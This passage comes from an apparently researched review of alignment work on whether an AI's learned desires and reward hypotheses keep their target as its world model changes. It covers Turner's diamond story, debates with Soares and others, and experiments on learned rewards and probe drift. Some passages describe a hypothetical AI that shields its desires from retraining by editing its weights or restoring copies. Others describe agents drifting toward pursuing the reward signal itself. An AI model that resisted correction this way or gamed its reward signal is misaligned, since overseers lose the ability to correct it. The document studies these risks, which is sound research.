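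Byrnes considers changing concepts the main danger of updating an agent's desires too little. A concept is a loose bundle of associations that shift as the agent learns, so a desire attached to it has an unstable basis. Suppose designers find the concept of human flourishing in an agent's world model, make it strongly desirable and protect that desire from further updates. New technology might then allow an action that fits some of the concept's associations very well and others badly. Byrnes can't say what the agent would do, since that depends on its code. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with better ones that start with no value attached, and become indifferent.

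Indifference of this kind seems permanent only if desires have stopped updating. If they are still updating, the new concepts acquire value from later reward, and the signal competes with them for that value on equal terms. In the toy model, two new concepts that both start at zero and always respond together each end up with half the value. A change of concepts can therefore undo the protection that an early desire gave.

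People may underestimate the problem because of how they use words like "flourishing". A person who is asked whether some strange future counts as flourishing consults their own feelings about it, so the answer seems right to them almost by definition. An AI without those feelings has only the learned concept. One commenter replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes agreed that current language models are basically fine and credited this mostly to imitation of human writing, but he expects reinforcement learning to matter more over time.

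### An agent that protects its desires

Some of the work of preventing bad updates might fall to the agent itself. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) tells a detailed story in which an AI learns to value diamonds while it is still simple and goes on valuing them as it becomes far more capable. (In the story it also kills everyone. Alex Turner allows this because the only question is whether the AI keeps its target.)

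The AI starts with a world model trained on images, text and human demonstrations, so it has a concept of diamonds before it receives any reward. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. It learns something like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it". Turner calls this kind of learned influence on decisions a *shard*. The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess, but each ends at a diamond.

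Meanwhile the world model keeps learning and may form concepts quite unlike human ones. Turner expects the diamond concept to survive because it already guides the AI to reward, so each reward reinforces it and leaves little reinforcement for rival concepts. This is close to blocking in the toy model, though Turner's AI uses a different learning rule. Turner also expects the AI to develop only a weak desire for reward itself, since it learns about its training process after it has come to want diamonds. This directly answers the argument that a richer world model favours the signal, but it depends on the AI learning in that order.

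A commenter questioned whether early learning has so much influence in large networks, arguing that a training step strengthens everything that would have contributed to the right result, and that very large networks may behave more like a Bayesian reasoner that keeps many hypotheses. The toy model gives some support to both sides. A rival desire gains nothing while the old desire accounts for all the reward, but it starts to gain strength as soon as the old desire no longer does, which happens when the diamond concept changes.

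Later in the story, the AI understands its own training well enough to predict how an update would change what it wants. Like Hibbard's agent, which judges any new utility function by its current one, it avoids updates that would weaken its desire for diamonds, because fewer diamonds would then be made. It might briefly set its learning rate to zero, restore a saved copy of itself, or test the update on an isolated copy first. Turner points out that the AI has advantages over human trainers, because it can read and edit its own weights and its successor will run on a modified version of its own thinking.

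Byrnes accepts this as a strong default. For example, someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. But he doesn't consider it inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older.

The AI also has to want diamonds to exist in the future. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined walking to work through a passage that smells terrible. Your dislike of the smell would give you no reason to object to wearing a mask, because it only responds to smells you notice. Similarly, the rule "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" gives the AI no reason to reject a plan to delete that rule. Turner expects the desire for future diamonds to develop as the shard becomes involved in planning.

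### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, expects the plan to fail before and during this process. He thinks training on tasks hard enough to make the AI intelligent would also reward it for other things, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Even the training on diamonds would make the AI want glittering things, stones cut in certain ways, and to be near diamonds rather than for diamonds to exist.

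Once the AI starts to reflect on these desires, the outcome depends on how it settles conflicts between them. Soares gives the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. Either feeling could survive reflection, even though the enjoyment is much stronger.

Turner agreed that reflection could be sensitive in this way, and wanted a proper theory of it. But if the desire for diamonds is strong when the AI reflects, that desire will weigh against any settlement that produces few diamonds. Most of the other desires compete with it only for resources, so the AI can satisfy several at once, perhaps by using one comet for diamonds and another for something else. Another participant thought the desires most involved in planning would determine the settlement, and the AI would treat the rest as urges to work around, like a craving for ice cream.

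Soares and Turner also judged the plan by different standards. The original diamond problem asks for an agent that reliably maximises diamonds, and Soares values it as a test of whether anyone knows how to aim a mind at a target. Turner wanted an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, among other things, and thinks a pure maximiser is the wrong thing to try to build. An AI with several desires, including one for diamonds, could therefore meet Turner's goal without solving Soares's problem.

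### What the AI would have to know, and when

Turner's argument that the AI will protect its desire is strongest for changes in how much it wants diamonds. Changes in what it counts as a diamond are harder to prevent, because the AI has to foresee them. It can predict that repeated rewards for gaining power will make it want power more, but it can't predict exactly how nuclear physics will alter its concept of carbon without already knowing nuclear physics. Trying the new theory on an isolated copy partly solves this problem, since the AI can observe how the copy behaves instead of predicting it.

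To judge whether the copy still wants the same thing, the AI then has to translate between the two sets of concepts. It can check that the old and new concepts agree on familiar stones. But the old concept doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond, so a copy that values the stone and a copy that doesn't will both pass this check. The AI could refuse to update the concept, but then any fake it can't detect with its old model would satisfy it, as with the wax apricot.

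The AI also has to be able to do all this before the damaging change comes. Its concepts start changing early in training, long before it can inspect its own weights, and until then it depends on the reinforcement of the diamond concept. By the time it can protect its desires, the strongest may be for glitter or for the signal, and the same reasoning will then lead it to preserve that desire.

Turner lists one such change as an open question. An AI that thinks of itself as a robot with a body might realise that it is running on computers spread across a server farm, and it is unclear what "near a diamond" would then mean to it. This discovery is part of learning what it is, so the AI may make it at the same time as it gains the ability to protect its desires, or even earlier. This seems the least secure step in Turner's story.

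### Whether new understanding brings new values

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI alignment researcher, asks in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022) whether an agent can learn a great deal without its values changing. He presents a dilemma. If the agent fully absorbs a new way of understanding the world, the language in which it states its values changes, and translating them may involve free choices that could change the values themselves. If it keeps the new understanding separate, something else has to develop and apply that understanding, and this may have aims of its own that conflict with the agent's.

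Benson-Tilsen uses "values" very broadly, for almost any way in which part of a mind controls something, which makes the dilemma easier to reach. In a narrower sense, a lot of new understanding brings no new values, as the fact about Kampala shows. The essay also suggests a way out. The agent could act on a new theory only when the theory describes the consequences in terms that have a clear meaning in the old language. A diamond agent would use nuclear physics to make carbon-12 diamonds and leave carbon-14 alone. This is cautious and probably workable for a while, but the agent gives up more and more options as the old language covers less of what it knows.

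*Ah Motiva 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) considers values about how to decide. For example, people who want a parliamentary government want a parliament to settle budgets and laws, but don't thereby want any particular budget or law. They also want it to settle questions nobody has thought of yet, so a value like this can extend to a world described in new terms. But if a new technology gives power to people outside parliament, and parliament doesn't understand the technology well enough to control it, those people's values will replace the parliamentary one.

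An agent with a value of this kind would need only a procedure for getting an answer about carbon-14, such as asking the people who trained it, rather than a ready answer. The procedure then has to keep its target, and an agent that can influence the answers has a reason to do so, as Armstrong pointed out about questions to humans.

### How people manage

People's picture of the world has changed greatly, and they mostly still love their families. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and ethics, doubts that this is much evidence that desires survive such changes. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare coins around the house and has goals defined over everyday objects. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics. The new model contains no coins for the goals to refer to, so the robot crashes.

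Dai thinks people avoid the crash by never replacing their everyday model of the world. That model contains oneself, other people and inert matter as basic things, and it treats pain almost as a label attached to a person. People keep the model and their values as they are and use physics for particular calculations, so nobody has to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai calls this clever but doubts it will still work if people can have a million copies or merge their minds, because it will then be unclear where one person ends and another begins.

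Dai argues that even losing one's belief in God isn't a severe change of ontology, since the new model is the old one with a single kind of thing removed. If that is right, human history contains few real tests of how values survive such a change, and the reassuring cases are mainly ones where people kept using the old ontology. Dai also thinks there may be no principled way to translate human values into a new ontology. A commenter thought it more likely that there would be too many acceptable translations.

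Free will is a closer test. According to the same discussion, when people learn that their choices have physical causes, some deny it, some revise their idea of free will to fit, and some conclude that free will doesn't exist. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that this matters for AI. We ordinarily say that Bob manipulated Ahmed when Ahmed's action traces back to Bob's free will instead of Ahmed's own. This treats free will as a cause that is itself uncaused. An AI that understands people well will see that all of Ahmed's desires have causes, including the ones he is proudest of, and the distinction between advice and manipulation will become less clear.

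Byrnes went through several proposed definitions of manipulation and found none that solved his problem. Penalising an AI for any change it causes in what people want, for example, would also penalise it for telling someone a plain fact that changes what they want. He expects advanced AI to have concepts that track the world closely, and desires attached to those concepts. If training gives an AI a desire not to manipulate people, the AI might therefore lose that desire by coming to understand them better.

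### Facts about learning and standards for sameness

Experiments could settle several of these disagreements, because they are about what learning does. Researchers could test whether an early desire prevents later ones from forming in large networks, and whether it still does so after the world model changes. They could also test whether new concepts start without value or inherit it from the concepts they replace, and whether agents learn to foresee changes in their own desires before or after their concepts shift. Turner and Soares make different predictions about such questions, and neither had much direct evidence.

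Other disagreements would remain even with a complete record of the agent's training. *Value systematization* describes agents that come to represent their old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Suppose the diamond agent comes to value all hard, regular crystals, with diamonds as one example. It still rewards every diamond it used to reward, but it may fill the world with sapphires. One could call this a new value or a better understanding of the old one. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that what an agent cares about lies partly in how it divides up the possibilities, and not only in the rewards it assigns to them. On that view, changing the divisions changes the values to some extent, even if every reward carries over.

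The definition of anchoring counts an agent as having lost its target if it starts to reward sapphires it used to ignore, even if the change seemed natural to the agent. But if the agent's earlier desire never covered carbon-14, nothing in the agent's past determines which way of extending that desire is faithful. People who want a particular answer in such cases have to supply it themselves, preferably before the agent can refuse the correction.

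## Experiments with learned rewards and changing models

To test directly whether a reward hypothesis keeps its target, an experiment needs an agent that learns its hypothesis from rewards and whose ontology then changes. After the change, the agent must face situations in which the feature and the signal don't occur together, such as a fake apricot that fools the observer. The researchers should record what the agent does before it receives any reward, because a reward for the fake apricot would teach it to pursue the signal. They also need a second agent that has the larger ontology from the start. If both agents pursue the signal, the change of ontology isn't the cause.

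Armstrong (2021) proposed an experiment in *Immobile AI makes a move* that comes close to testing whether a reward hypothesis keeps its target when the agent's world model changes. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world can't move or turn, but it has a laser for picking up objects. It earns reward by sliding black cubes into the lower right corner of its view, where a second agent collects them. The first agent then becomes able to walk around. It keeps learning about the world but learns nothing more about its reward.

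While the agent was fixed in place, the bottom right of its view was always the same spot in the world, but once it can move, the two can differ. The agent could return to its old position and keep passing cubes along, or it could turn its head so that a cube drifts down and to the right in its view. Armstrong wanted to know whether an agent would come up with both reward functions, and what it would need to choose between them. The proposal included no results. One commenter compared it to inverse reward design, a method that considers many possible reward functions, and said at least one project had found that method hard to scale up.

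The experiments that researchers have run each cover only part of this.

### Rewards for screens that never appear

A reward function can be right about every real situation and still mislead an agent that plans with an imperfect world model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) showed this with Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit earns 10 and a bullseye earns 20, and the explosion shows which kind of hit it was. The agent's world model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of pixels around it. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, the model predicts a misshapen explosion that never appears in the real game.

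The agent's record of real screens and rewards doesn't determine what reward it should expect from a misshapen explosion, because no real screen contains one. If the model produces this shape whenever a bullet hits a bullseye, the best answer for planning would be 20, but that value depends on this particular model.

Talvitie's remedy is to run the game and the model side by side, with the same starting point and the same actions. The reward function then learns to give each imagined screen the reward that the game paid at the same step. If *s* is the real state, *z* the imagined one and *a* the action, training tries to reduce

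Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(*s*, *a*) − R̂(*z*, *a*)|,

where R is the real reward, R̂ is the learned reward function, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps *t* count for less. In a deterministic game, if the agent chooses its imagined actions without looking at the imagined states, this sum is an upper limit on the average error in the agent's estimates of total reward. The sum can be small even when the imagined screens are wrong.

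The experiments compared three reward functions, averaging over 50 runs: a hand-written rule that checked for the game's exact explosions, a function learned from real screens, and a function learned from imagined screens. With a patch that was too small, the hand-written rule failed, even though it was correct for every real screen and Talvitie had trained the world model to stay stable over long imagined sequences. The function learned from real screens also did poorly. The one learned from imagined screens did about as well as planning with a perfect world model. It also did best in a version where the bullseyes moved from side to side in a way the model couldn't predict.

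The agent's ontology doesn't change in this experiment, because every state is still a grid of pixels. But the imagined explosions pose the same problem as states of a new model, and running the game and the model together is a practical way to find which real situation each explosion corresponds to. This trains the reward function to predict the signal, which is harmless in Shooter because the signal is always right. If someone covered the magic box's camera with paper during the paired runs, however, the function would learn to predict the number on the paper.

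### An agent that revises its list of objects

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the agent must discover. The agent sees only pixels and rewards, and later levels can introduce new objects and rules. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent for these games that revises its ontology as it plays. The agent uses Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, to keep notes in English and to write a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. It also keeps a table of the effects each action has had on each type of object.

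The table is how the agent notices that its ontology is missing something. The games are deterministic, so if the same action has different effects on the same type of object in the same surroundings, the agent's description probably leaves out a relevant difference. In one of the paper's examples, the "right" action has moved the player six times and done nothing four times. The agent estimates the probability of an effect as

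(1 + *C*) / (*m* + *n*),

where *C* is how often it has seen that effect, *n* is the number of observations and *m* is the number of possible effects. With two possible effects, the probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12. The agent then computes the entropy of these probabilities and divides it by the largest possible value, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.98 out of 1.

Suppose the agent considers a new property, whether there is a wall to the player's right. All six moves happened without a wall, and all four failures happened with one. Splitting the observations this way lowers the average uncertainty to about 0.59, and more observations would lower it further. The system accepts a new distinction if the uncertainty falls by at least 0.05 and at least one of the new groups has enough observations with nearly the same outcome. Courtis and colleagues call the overall figure "ontology error"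 in their records but prefer "aggregate uncertainty", because hidden states and mistakes in tracking objects can also raise it.

The agent's reward hypothesis is a condition on the objects it has identified, for example that a door is unlocked and the player is standing at it. When the agent's predictions fail, the language model can rewrite any part of the program, including the list of objects and the reward function. The agent doesn't use a translation map to carry the old condition into the new ontology. The system accepts the new program only if it reproduces all the recorded rewards and the relevant parts of all the recorded states. In one game, the agent predicted that it would win by filling three cups. It filled all three at once, got no reward and noted that this wasn't the goal.

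The method works well for playing the games. Courtis and colleagues report a score of 78.4% on a measure that compares the agent's efficiency with a human player's, against 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The agent completed 20 of the 25 games. Without the table of effects, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. In one demanding game, the agent took an average of 217 actions to clear the first three levels with persistent notes and 438 without them.

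This agent learns a reward hypothesis and changes its ontology, so it meets two of the three requirements. But the score doesn't show whether the hypothesis kept its target when the ontology changed. An agent could replace a correct goal with a different one that fits the same rewards, and the change would affect its score only if the two goals diverged in a later level.

None of the reported games separates the goal from the reward signal. The agent also runs in a container without access to the game's code or the network, so it can't easily interfere with the signal. Courtis and colleagues did have to guard against a related shortcut, in which a program would reproduce past rewards perfectly by looking them up in the agent's records, without describing any goal. Their system therefore rejects programs that refer to the file containing those records. Checking against past rewards wouldn't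 have excluded such a program or a hypothesis about the reward signal.

### Coins, walls and coloured bars

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past lava and monsters to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. Its rewards therefore fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward comes from the coin, and that it comes from reaching the right-hand end. They tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place, without giving it any information about rewards.

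The trained agent mostly went right. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. To give an agent the other hypothesis, the team used a proprietary method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards. ACE then compared what the agent had seen there with the training data and produced two reward functions, one for each hypothesis. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person chose one function after looking at a high-scoring picture for each, and the agent then trained on that function.

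| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always moving right, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

A single choice by a person therefore helped a lot, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't compare it with an agent trained on real rewards in the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many misses come from a poor reward function and how many from lava and monsters.

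Averaging worked fairly well because an agent can often collect the coin and then continue to the wall. It would work less well when the hypotheses compete. In the earlier magic box example, an agent that averaged the display and camera hypotheses chose to hold a piece of paper in front of the camera.

*Alignment can improve generalisation*, which announced the CoinRun result, also describes a test with images. The training pictures showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. A classifier could learn to use only the bars, since they are much simpler than facial expressions. ACE separated the two features, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

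An earlier method, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains several image classifiers to agree on the labelled images and disagree on unlabelled ones, which encourages them to use different features. It worked even when a misleading feature matched the label in every training image, while several older methods failed in that case.

These experiments separate two features of the world or of an image, neither of which is the reward signal, and they leave the input format unchanged. They do show that a learner can recover a hypothesis that ordinary training would have ignored, provided it has unlabelled examples that break the correlation between the two features. An agent that had never seen anything block the magic box's camera would have no such examples.

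A commenter on the announcement was less worried about this kind of failure. The commenter argued that an AI able to do science would notice that the coin and the right-hand end were both possible goals, then ask a person or try each one to see which brought reward. That seems right for those two goals. But if one of the candidates is the signal, trying each one is the same as Cohen's test with the piece of paper, and the test will favor the signal.

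### Readouts that go out of date

A reward predictor like Dreamer's is a *readout*, a component that computes an output from a network's internal state. If further training changes that state, an old readout may stop working. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a Dreamer-type model on recordings of people playing LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They trained the reward predictor together with the internal state, so the predictor could adjust as the state changed.

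Even this arrangement didn't guarantee good plans. In one run, the average score from planning with the model rose to 153 after 310 passes through the data and collapsed after 380, while the model's predictions on held-out recordings kept improving. Other runs with the same data and settings didn't collapse. Smolyanskiy and Shock tried 108 statistics computable without playing the game, and none reliably predicted a collapse. They withdrew an earlier claim that one of their own measures could. They didn't freeze the reward predictor while the rest of the model kept training, so the experiment doesn't show how soon a frozen predictor would fail.

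Studies of language models come closer to testing that. Researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects some property from a network's internal state, on one version of a network and apply it unchanged to a later version. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) did this with probes that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The later versions were chat models and models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning.

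The direction in the network's internal space that separates harmful from harmless requests turned by 17° to 35° between versions, but the old probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the models trained to imitate reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the two groups, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the turn alone.

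The probes also kept their faults. On a second set of requests, they flagged 29% to 42% of those that sounded harmful but weren't, so they were partly detecting alarming language. Unlike most of the other studies, Tsatsos's separates a feature from its usual sign, in this case harmfulness from alarming language. It also shows that a readout can keep working after the network changes and still partly track the wrong thing.

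Other probes went out of date quickly. In Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the performance of probes on a model that was still training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was still in the network, in a different form. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new versions and fitted a linear transformation plus a shift between their internal states. This map needed no labels and restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss.

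Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared unchanged probes with probes refitted to each later version of a model. The models read a list of arbitrary pairs, then some distracting text, and then had to recall what one item was paired with. After the initial training, the accuracy of the two kinds of probe changed differently. An unchanged probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a refitted probe could still find.

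How well a readout works after the model changes also depends on where it takes its input. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for information about a text's authorship. Probes from the original model worked nearly as well on the later one when they read its internal state at the words of the text, but transferred only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed few of a model's internal features, and changed them most in the late layers. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. A reward predictor that reads late layers may therefore need repair more often than one that reads earlier layers.

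Good behaviour doesn't reliably show that an old readout still fits. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), some measures of a model's behaviour got worse during training on examples and then partly recovered, but the model's internal states kept moving away from where they started.

Designers of reward models have responded to this drift in opposite ways. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a term to the reward that depends on a network's internal description of the prompt and the answer. The trained model won 90.8% of comparisons on a standard test of answer quality when a frozen copy of the network supplied the description, and 87.1% when the network being trained supplied it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model the current network's internal states, on the grounds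 that a reward model that doesn't adapt becomes less accurate as the network changes. A frozen copy is more stable but doesn't include anything the network has learned since it was copied.

### What this means for the slide toward the signal

None of these experiments shows an agent abandoning a feature of the world for the reward signal because its ontology changed, or resisting the signal after such a change. The evidence bears on parts of the argument, and it suggests that the danger depends on how designers repair an outdated reward function.

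A readout can stop working if nobody repairs it. Dingeto's probes ended up performing close to chance. An agent that used such a probe as its reward function would lose the signal as its target and pursue something nearly arbitrary.

Retraining the readout gives it a target again, but that target depends on the labels. Researchers chose the labels in the probe studies, whereas a reinforcement learning agent normally has only its rewards. Talvitie's remedy trains on those rewards, and OPINE-World checks its programs against them. Under either method, a hypothesis about the signal would do at least as well as one about the world. This supports the argument's claim that past rewards can't protect a hypothesis about the world, but it doesn't show that agents will adopt one about the signal. In CoinRun, the agent learned to go right rather than to find the coin, apparently because going right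 was simpler. This suggests that an agent's default may depend on which hypothesis is simpler to learn.

Dingeto's map is the most promising repair for an agent that should keep its old target, because it doesn't use rewards. It is a practical version of the translation map φ for networks whose internal states have changed form. But it reconstructs the old network's internal state, including its limitations, so the repaired readout can't distinguish a wax apricot from a real one if the old network couldn't.

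With fairly modest changes, researchers could use a system like OPINE-World to test directly whether a reward hypothesis keeps its target. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever three cups are full, and the game gives a reward whenever the lamp is on. In early levels, the cups and the lamp always change together, and the agent treats them as a single object. In a later level, the agent learns that they are separate and can switch the lamp on while the cups are empty. The researchers would check which condition the agent writes into its reward function before it receives any reward on that level, and compare the result with that of an agent that saw the cups and the lamp as separate objects from the beginning.
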